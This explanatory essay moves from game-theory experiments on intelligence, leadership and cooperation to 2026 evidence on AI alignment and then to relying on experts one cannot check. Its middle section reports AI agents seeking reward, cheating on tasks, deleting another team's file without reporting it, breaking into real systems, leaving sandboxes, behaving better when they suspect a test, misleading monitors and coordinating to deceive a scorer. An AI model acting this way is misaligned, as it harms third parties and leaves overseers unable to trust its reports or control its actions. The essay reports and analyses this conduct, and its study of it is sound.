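The economists also had 60 other people play the game with only a 50% chance of another round, which makes future cooperation less valuable. Cooperation faded in both kinds of group, and if anything the lower scorers cooperated slightly more. Intelligence seems to have helped players notice when cooperating benefited them, and they stopped when it didn't, so the higher scorers were not simply nicer people.

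Intelligence also made little difference in games where cheating brings no immediate gain. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, and neither gains by switching to a hare while the other hunts the stag. Higher and lower scorers both learned to hunt the stag early on. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the economists suggest that less intelligent players tend to lose sight of a long-term goal when a short-term gain conflicts with it.

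Proto and his colleagues also sorted people by personality. Groups of agreeable people, who describe themselves as warm and considerate, and groups of conscientious people cooperated more, but only for a while. The economists conclude that intelligence is the main condition for a cooperative society and that warm feelings have only a small, passing effect. Experiments with strangers playing for small sums don't support such a strong conclusion. A questionnaire about being considerate is also a poor measure of the kind of devotion that Hinton hopes to build into AI.

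### Mixed groups

People of different abilities have to deal with one another in ordinary life, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, compared groups separated by intelligence with mixed ones. Of the 214 people they recruited at the University of Heidelberg, 108 played in separated groups and 106 in mixed groups. The lower scorers had IQs of roughly 76 to 106, and the higher scorers 102 to 127. Nobody told the players how the groups had been formed, and only one later mentioned intelligence as a possible basis for the grouping.

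In the first 20 games, the mixed groups cooperated about 22 percentage points more often than the lower-scoring groups and 10 percentage points less often than the higher-scoring groups. Their cooperation rate was about 6 percentage points higher than it would have been if mixing had simply averaged the other two rates. Their players also earned about 1.5 points more per round than the average for the separated groups.

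Mixing helped the lower scorers and hurt the higher scorers. The lower scorers' gain lasted to the end of the experiment. After the 20th game, the higher-scoring groups still cooperated somewhat more than the mixed groups, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Proto and colleagues attribute these results to players' mistakes. A player may forget how she planned to respond to her partner's last move, or she may remember the plan but choose the wrong action through inattention. The economists estimated how often this happened by finding the strategy that best fitted each player's choices and counting the choices that didn't fit it. When players were grouped with others of similar scores, higher scorers chose the wrong action about 2.8% of the time and lower scorers about 7.1%. Two players have about an 80% chance of getting through a four-round game without a wrong action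 at the lower rate, but only about a 55% chance at the higher rate.

A mistaken defection looks just like a deliberate one, so a single slip can end cooperation between two players who both want it. When slips are rare, forgiving one is worthwhile because many more rounds of cooperation will probably follow. Forgiveness is less useful when slips are common, because the partner may soon slip again. If a partner responds completely at random, cooperating now doesn't make the partner more likely to cooperate later, so a selfish player does best by always defecting. In the economists' model, a population whose members make more mistakes is therefore more likely to end up with harsh strategies.

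After a partner had defected against them, the higher scorers were less likely to cooperate in mixed groups than among themselves, as the model predicts. The lower scorers made fewer mistakes in mixed groups. A strategy of always defecting fitted their choices 13% of the time there, compared with 29% among themselves. They seem to have learned from partners who cooperated consistently and punished defection.

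People sometimes forgive mistakes. In an earlier experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber sometimes changed a player's choice at random, and players became more forgiving. They knew that their partners were not to blame, and punishing a partner could not prevent the next error. A superintelligence might likewise forgive human errors if it understood their cause, but a selfish one would do so only when it benefited from forgiving them.

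The higher scorers also could not choose their partners. In the early games they would have earned more by playing only with one another. A superintelligence might have that choice, because it could deal with copies of itself.

### When players know who is more intelligent

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested what happens when players know about the difference in their intelligence. They had 100 people play the same prisoner's dilemma. Some saw their own test score and their partner's approximate score marked on a line on the screen. After ten games, these players cooperated in the first round of a game about 15 percentage points less often than players who saw no scores.

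The change came mainly from the higher scorer in each pair, and it was greater when the scores were further apart. The lower scorers changed less, so they more often cooperated with someone who defected. They earned about 2.3 points less in the opening round than lower scorers in games without disclosure, while the higher scorers' earnings hardly changed. Lambrecht and colleagues think the more intelligent players didn't trust their partners to see why cooperation was worthwhile. A superintelligence would know how far behind people were without seeing their test scores.

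The weaker side did better when it had more to lose. In another game, the battle of the sexes, the players get nothing unless they agree on one of two outcomes, and each prefers a different one. In one version, the player who gets their way receives 48 points and the other receives 25. When 170 people played it, those who knew they had the higher score insisted on their preferred outcome more often. The lower scorers got their preferred outcome less often, and pairs failed to agree more often.

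Another 160 people played a version in which the player who gave way received only 12. This time the higher scorers did not insist more when they knew the scores, and the lower scorers got their way about 5 percentage points more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the lower scorers were less willing to give way for so little, which discouraged the higher scorers from pressing them. The lower scorers had this leverage because either player could refuse and leave both with nothing. People would not have it over a superintelligence that could get what it wanted without their agreement.

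### Leaders who are hard to follow

A group may also fail to benefit from a very intelligent member because the others won't follow that person. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 379 mid-level leaders, nearly all from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated their leadership, including how well they inspired others, set strategy and helped people do their work. Ratings rose with the leader's IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

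The psychologist Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. His theory starts by assuming that people want a leader who solves problems better than they do. If nothing else mattered, more intelligence would always help a leader, but each increase would help less than the one before. For example, in a group with an average IQ of 100, a leader with an IQ of 116 is more intelligent than 84% of the members, and one with an IQ of 132 is more intelligent than 98%.

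But people must also understand what the leader proposes. Simonton assumed that they can follow someone who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent, or 16 IQ points on the scale he used. Meanwhile, members who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas. Let *z* be the leader's advantage over the group's average in standard deviations, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader. The leader's influence then depends on

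[Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

The first bracket is the share of members who are less intelligent than the leader but close enough to follow. The second is the share who are more intelligent and may become critics. The difference is greatest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2. The table shows how the difference changes in a group with an average IQ of 100.

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent members who can follow | More intelligent members | Difference (percentage points) |
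|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 108 | 38.3% | 30.9% | 7.4 |
| 119 | 30.8% | 11.8% | 19.1 |
| 132 | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |
| 148 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.0 |

The best IQ for a leader therefore depends on the group. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted a peak at 124. The peak they observed, 120, was within the margin of error.

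The evidence for the decline is weaker than the sample of 379 leaders suggests, because only 171 of them took the intelligence test. Their average IQ was about 111. If their scores followed a normal distribution, only about 40 scored above the IQ at which ratings peaked, including about ten above 130. The researchers did not test the subordinates, so they could not check directly whether a leader's ratings depended on the gap in intelligence between them.

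Even if the decline is real, it concerns how people rated these leaders, and a leader may get good results without being rated highly. Antonakis and colleagues expect intelligence to matter a great deal for objective results. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. Those ratings are opinions too, but historians know how a president's decisions turned out. But the psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and the most intelligent presidents had won their elections by the narrowest margins.

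Simonton's formula implies that almost nobody could understand a superintelligence, so people might reject its advice even when the advice was good. But the theory assumes that a leader presents ideas in the same way to everyone. A leader who simplifies them may seem condescending to some members of the group and unsophisticated to others. An AI can explain its ideas to each person separately, in terms that suit them, so it might avoid this problem and be very popular. Its popularity would then indicate the quality of its advice no better than the managers' ratings indicated their results.

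### When one side can barely punish the other

The differences in intelligence in these experiments are tiny compared with the one between a person and a superintelligence. All the players were human and could understand the rules. Within a single session, many of the lower scorers learned to cooperate nearly as well as the higher scorers. In the prisoner's dilemma, either player could punish the other for cheating, because defecting lowered the partner's payoff by the same amount whatever the defector's test score.

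We can use the game's own payoffs to see how much this matters. Suppose that both players use a grim trigger, so one defection ends their cooperation for good. The discount factor δ is here simply the chance that there will be another round. A player who always cooperates can expect 48/(1 − δ) points. One who cheats gets 50 points once and 25 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

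δ ≥ (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08.

In the main experiments δ was 0.75, far above the minimum of 0.08 needed for cooperation to last. Yet cooperation faded when δ was 0.5, which is also well above the minimum. The formula applies once both players expect cooperation, but a player who cooperates in the first round risks getting only 12 points. When δ is 0.75, this risk is worth taking if she thinks her partner has more than about a 16% chance of cooperating too, compared with about 38% when δ is 0.5.

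Now suppose that one player is so strong that the other's defection barely hurts it. The stronger player might be able to get elsewhere most of what the weaker one provides. If it gets *t* points in the round when it cheats and *d* points in every later round, it will keep cooperating only if

δ ≥ (*t* − 48)/(*t* − *d*).

The table, which is not from the studies, applies this formula to different values of *d*. One column uses the experiment's reward of 50 points for cheating, and the other uses 80.

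| Stronger player's points per round while punished (*d*) | Cost of the punishment per round | Lowest δ if cheating brings 50 | Lowest δ if cheating brings 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, as in the experiments | 23 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 47 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 47.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| 48 or more | None | None | None |

With the experiment's payoffs and a δ of 0.75, even a weak punishment keeps the stronger player honest. Losing one point in each later round is enough, because cheating gains it only two points. If cheating raised its score for the round to 80 points, the punishment would have to take away nearly 11 points a round. A superintelligence that could seize people's land and power stations would have much more to gain than the equivalent of two points. And once punishment takes nothing from it, patience no longer keeps it honest, as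 in Thompson's model when the AI can replace people.

The weaker player loses much more when cooperation breaks down. If *d* is 47.9, the stronger player loses a tenth of a point per round, while the weaker player drops from 48 points to 25.

*Social dilemmas among unequals*, by Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about inequality in general. It notes that cooperation based on returning favours requires people to be equal enough to face similar consequences when they cooperate or defect. Hilbe told Nautilus that the team's most robust result was that too much inequality is always bad for cooperation. The team studied groups contributing to a shared good, not people of different intelligence, but the same reasoning applies when greater intelligence brings greater power.

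Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had strong and weak players meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also punish each other. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit, and sometimes made them more likely to keep defecting and hit back. So people might do better to show a superintelligence that they are reliable partners than to threaten it. But the players always had points to gain from one another, so this would help only if the superintelligence still wanted something from people.

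Weak players may also be reluctant to use what power they have. In a follow-up experiment, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, strong players punished more often than weak ones and tended to punish weak partners. Weak players were less likely to punish a strong partner. People who could still punish a superintelligence in some way might similarly hold back for fear of retaliation.

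## What do today's models show about whether AI stays on our side?

If people couldn't punish a superintelligence, how it treated them would depend largely on the aims its developers had given it. Developers already try to give good aims to the AI models they sell. These models are not superintelligent, but researchers can test them thousands of times. In 2026, researchers learned a good deal about how the models behave and a little about why.

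### How developers try to give models good aims

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it knowledge and skills but doesn't make it reliably helpful or honest. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and the model learns to do more of whatever scored well.

For conversation, developers often start by asking people which of two answers they prefer. People can't compare millions of answers, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model scores one answer *r* points above another, it usually predicts that people would prefer that answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*r*)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Developers can also replace the human judges with an AI model that compares answers against written principles. Anthropic calls its principles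 for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a Model Spec. For programming and mathematics, a program usually grades the answer by testing it.

Training can improve a model's conduct beyond the situations the training covers. OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using about 51,000 training attempts. The model improved in subject areas left out of its training, and it became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

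### Why good behaviour can have several causes

A grader scores what a model does, regardless of why. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

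Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by the internal computations that influence their actions, which gain or lose influence during training. An honest answer might come from a general tendency to be honest or from working out that the grader rewards honesty. Both earn the same score, so the score gives no basis for strengthening one over the other. The two lead to different behavior only when the grader stops rewarding honesty or there is no grader.

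Højmark and colleagues call the second cause reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model may pursue the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners was reward hacking but had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without reward hacking. It may consider cheating on a programming test but write honest code, as its developers wanted, only because it expects the grader to catch any cheating.

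### An experiment on reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, looked for a way to tell these motives apart. They changed a model's beliefs about what its grader wanted by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. If they had just told the model, a capable one might have recognised the test and done whatever it thought the researchers hoped to see.

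Researchers made two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model follows its developers, the first copy should keep its promise more often than the second, and if it seeks reward, the second should keep it more often.

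The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning.

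The training run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so these figures suggest what this kind of capability training can do when nothing counteracts it, not how a finished product would behave. The invented documents might also have made one side's wishes more vivid than the other's, although the researchers matched them for length, variety and tone.

A second set of tests makes that explanation less likely. The researchers gave different authorities conflicting preferences about trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict did not involve the grader, its choices changed comparatively little. The researchers had also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority, and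 it identified the right authority.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on another model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, and researchers need to find out which features of the training do.

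Varied training may be one reason models learn to seek reward. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn a reward. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn a reward in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training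 is varied enough.

This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual way to fix narrow mistakes. If they had put the coin in a different place each time, the game-playing agent could not have succeeded by always running right. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants will succeed however they vary the training.

### How often models cheat

Most tests measure models' behavior rather than their motives. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and gives each one's average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the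 scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
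| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The uncertainty is too large to rank models with similar scores. Faisal reports that the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating, and some of the most capable models cheat least, so greater ability has not so far meant worse conduct. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

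Even a low rate of cheating matters when a model does many tasks. A model that cheated in 0.8% of runs would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%.

Other testers found cheating to be common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get round the rules in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

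Users also report problems outside tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) severe. The complaints show that agents misbehave during real work, but not how often, because nobody has verified them or knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one.

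### Four break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing an exercise that required it to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

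Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abandon its task.

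Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided this description was too generous. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points, changing the evidence in front of the model. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't much change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to think the systems were real.

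Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and pursued the task recklessly. Its researchers found no sign in these four cases that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. The researchers also scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

Another incident in 2026 did show signs of deceit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate British test in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions. Stokel-Walker reported on that evaluation for *Scientific American* in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

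These faults are less alarming than a plan to seize power, and they may be easier to correct. When Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.7 hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. But the faults would matter a great deal in a superintelligence that people relied on. It could be sincerely trying to cure a disease and still convince itself that a dangerous experiment was safe.

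It might also convince its overseers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded them too.

### Fewer violations and more suspicion

Anthropic's newer models do better. The company built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

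Anthropic also set tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. Mythos 5 was again the most willing to leave. The newer models still left sometimes, though less often, and Anthropic is too unsure of its test set-up to say how worrying that is. Mythos 5 also seems unusually bad, so comparing later models with it may make progress look faster than it was.

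One explanation for the improvement is that the training worked. Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct to its reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not seen. This supports the idea that developers can find a fault, train against it and release a better model.

Another possible explanation is that newer models are better at noticing tests. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which they set the grader's preferred programming style against the users'. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote its code in the users' style. They chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

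An honest model may notice a test and behave just as it would anyway, so it matters more whether the suspicion changes a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to find out by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate was 34% without the line and only 7% with it.

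The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. But it shows how a test could understate cheating. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, the testers will record a cheating rate of about 8%. In ordinary work that arouses no suspicion, the model would cheat more than four times as often.

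In peralice's experiment, the newer model cheated less than its predecessor even without the added line. So some of the improvement is probably real, though we can't say how much.

Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so they might have held back in a real system. But Mythos 5 had also described real systems as simulations. A model that assumes its actions are harmless in a suspected test is still dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for one.

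Testers can't always tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased as training went on.

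### Gaps in the tests

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its tests now cover such cases, but it thinks other gaps probably remain. Building tests that show how a model will typically behave in use is, in its view, an unsolved research problem.

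Outside scrutiny can help a company find incidents it missed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents, and the company found it only after gathering material to share with METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it.

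Developers increasingly use one AI model to question another and look for hidden faults, but these automated tests have their own weaknesses. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) note that the auditing models often create unrealistic situations, and that earlier researchers found them largely ineffective against models deliberately hardened to resist them. When Rosu and Wang trained auditors with simple rewards, the auditors learned to cheat by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Training them by comparing pairs of investigations worked better.

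Gaps in the tests matter less while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever their goals. As models become more capable, that protection disappears, and people have to rely more on good training and on tests that can find its faults.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

Tests of today's models could help predict how a superintelligence would behave, but only if the causes of good behavior stayed the same as ability grew. A model that is honest because it cares about honesty might get better at being honest as it became more able, while one that is honest because graders reward honesty would still depend on the graders. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to fail where alignment matters most, when oversight is absent, flawed or powerless. Hinton's maternal AI, for example, would have to keep caring for people after nobody could judge how well it did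 so.

The temptations would also have to stay the same. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model would turn on people if it were sure of success. We give it 1,000 tests in which it can see that a betrayal would fail, and it passes them all. A loyal model would have passed them too, so the chance is still 10%. By contrast, a model that cheated at random in 1% of runs would have only about one chance in 23,000 of passing all 1,000 tests. Repeated testing is therefore very good at exposing carelessness and habitual cheating, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model is waiting for an opportunity. Testers could pretend to offer one, but this would work only if the model believed them.

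Bronson Schoen, who studies this kind of scheming at Apollo Research, doubts that today's incidents come from models with long-term plans. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he says that current models mostly seem to pursue rewards and graders' approval. But he warns that a model with a real long-term goal could look identical to one only gaming a test, and that this ambiguity will matter more as developers train models on much longer tasks.

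Schoen has also set out what developers would have to show to make a convincing case that a model isn't scheming: that its training didn't reward scheming, that strong tests suggest it has no tendency to scheme, that it never tried to scheme while the company was using it internally, and that they could detect scheming in its reasoning if it occurred. The evidence from 2026 weakens the claims about testing and detection in particular, since a model may behave differently when it notices a test, and may think about its grader without writing this down.

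New kinds of training could also change a model's motives. Schoen cautions that o3 almost certainly had no training with other agents, whereas newer models presumably have. A superintelligence would probably have had more reinforcement learning than o3, on more varied tasks. Van der Weij and colleagues expect these conditions to favour reward-seeking. Researchers would have to measure the superintelligence's motives rather than assume they matched those of earlier models.

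Finally, a superintelligence might consist of many copies working together, like Amodei's country of geniuses, and a group can behave worse than its members do alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents who rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. 94% of them cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted, and 34% did even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

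Faisal describes a similar case outside Vaid's experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed how they behaved together.

Researchers can improve the evidence by testing groups as well as single agents, and by repeating the experiment on reward-seeking with each new model to see whether the gap grows or shrinks as ability rises. That experiment is useful because it changes what a model believes about its grader without announcing a test. But all of these methods require people to recognise good conduct. People can easily tell that a model has broken a promise or deleted another team's file, but it would be much harder to tell whether a superintelligence had recommended the best cancer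 drug it knew of or only the second best.

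## Can people make good use of help they cannot fully check?

People already rely on much knowledge they can't check. A patient who takes a heart drug has usually not read the trials, and might not be able to judge them if she did. With a superintelligence, the specialists who now advise laypeople would be in the patient's position.

### Laypeople and experts

The philosopher Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to rely on help we cannot fully check. Suppose a doctor has good evidence that a drug works, and a patient has good reason to think the doctor has this evidence. The patient then has good reason to believe the drug works, even if she could never understand the evidence herself. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise objections, but usually only the expert can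 tell whether they are good.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took about 50 more, and one group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

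As an exception, Hardwig allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to believe an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Other experts need this exception less because they can test the expert's arguments and expose bad ones, which also protects laypeople. A superintelligence would have no human peers who could do this. So Hardwig gives people a good reason to defer to a superintelligence they know to be honest, but no way to find out whether it is.

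In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice often can't judge an argument directly, but she may notice that only one of two experts answers every objection. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though an unreliable one, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is. A superintelligence could probably out-argue any person from either side of a question, so winning an argument with people would be weak evidence that it was right.

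The agreement of other experts is worth more, but only if they would not all make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a novice who has no idea of the answer hears him say yes. He is nine times as likely to say this if the answer really is yes, so the novice should now be 90% confident. If a second expert agrees, she should multiply her odds by

P(second says yes | first says yes, and the answer is yes) / P(second says yes | first says yes, but the answer is no).

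If the second expert is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, this ratio is 9 again, so the odds become 81 to 1 and her confidence rises to about 98.8%. If the second expert always repeats the first, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 90%, however many such experts she asks. If he agrees 95% of the time when the first is right and repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, her confidence should rise only to about 93%.

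Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes and are intellectually "merely his clones". The other systems people could consult to check a superintelligence might be actual copies of it. Asking several copies could still catch random errors, because they might not all make the same ones, but they would share any fault that came from their training. Systems from competing companies would be a better check, unless the companies had trained them in much the same way.

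Human experts could also stop being independent of one another. If every doctor in a city consults the same AI, a patient who asks for a second opinion may get the same AI's opinion again. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should still judge the evidence for themselves, although much recent philosophy encourages everyone else to rely on others.

Credentials depend on examiners who know the subject. People could examine a superintelligence on what they already know, but beyond that they would need another AI as the examiner, and would have to decide whether to trust that one.

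A layperson can often find evidence of bias easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. People could find out just as easily who owned a superintelligence. Its own aims would be much harder to discover, as researchers have found with today's models.

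Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people could say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Novices can use this kind of evidence even if the expert is a superintelligence and the only other experts are copies of it, because they check its answers against the world rather than against another expert's answers. But a track record covers only questions whose answers eventually become obvious, and it is a good guide only if the expert keeps behaving as before.

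### A proof, a drug and an economic policy

How soon an answer becomes obvious depends on the problem. The verification gap is the difference between how hard an answer is to find and how hard it is to check. When an answer is much easier to check than to find, people can use help from a system they don't trust at all.

Mathematical proofs are the best case. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, took months to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but volunteers checked it in Lean within a day, without needing to know how Claude had found its ideas or why it had helped.

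A drug takes longer to check, but a trial can show that it works even if nobody understands why. Passing a trial is also stronger evidence that a drug works when more of the drugs tested work. Suppose a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. If one in ten of the drugs tested works, a third of those that pass are useless. If a good adviser raises the share that work to eight in ten, only about 1.4% of those that pass are useless. However, a trial covers only what the researchers measure while it lasts, so a three-year trial can't reveal a harm that appears after ten years.

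An economic policy may be almost as hard to check as to design. Suppose a reform adds half a percentage point to a country's yearly growth, making it about 16% richer after 30 years than it would have been without the reform. Growth also varies from year to year for other reasons, with a standard deviation of, say, 2 percentage points. The uncertainty in average growth over *n* years is then 2/√*n* points, which after 30 years is still 0.37 points, about three-quarters the size of the effect. Economists would have to wait 64 years for the effect to be twice the uncertainty, a common standard for ruling out chance. Even this assumes they know how fast the country would have grown on average without the reform.

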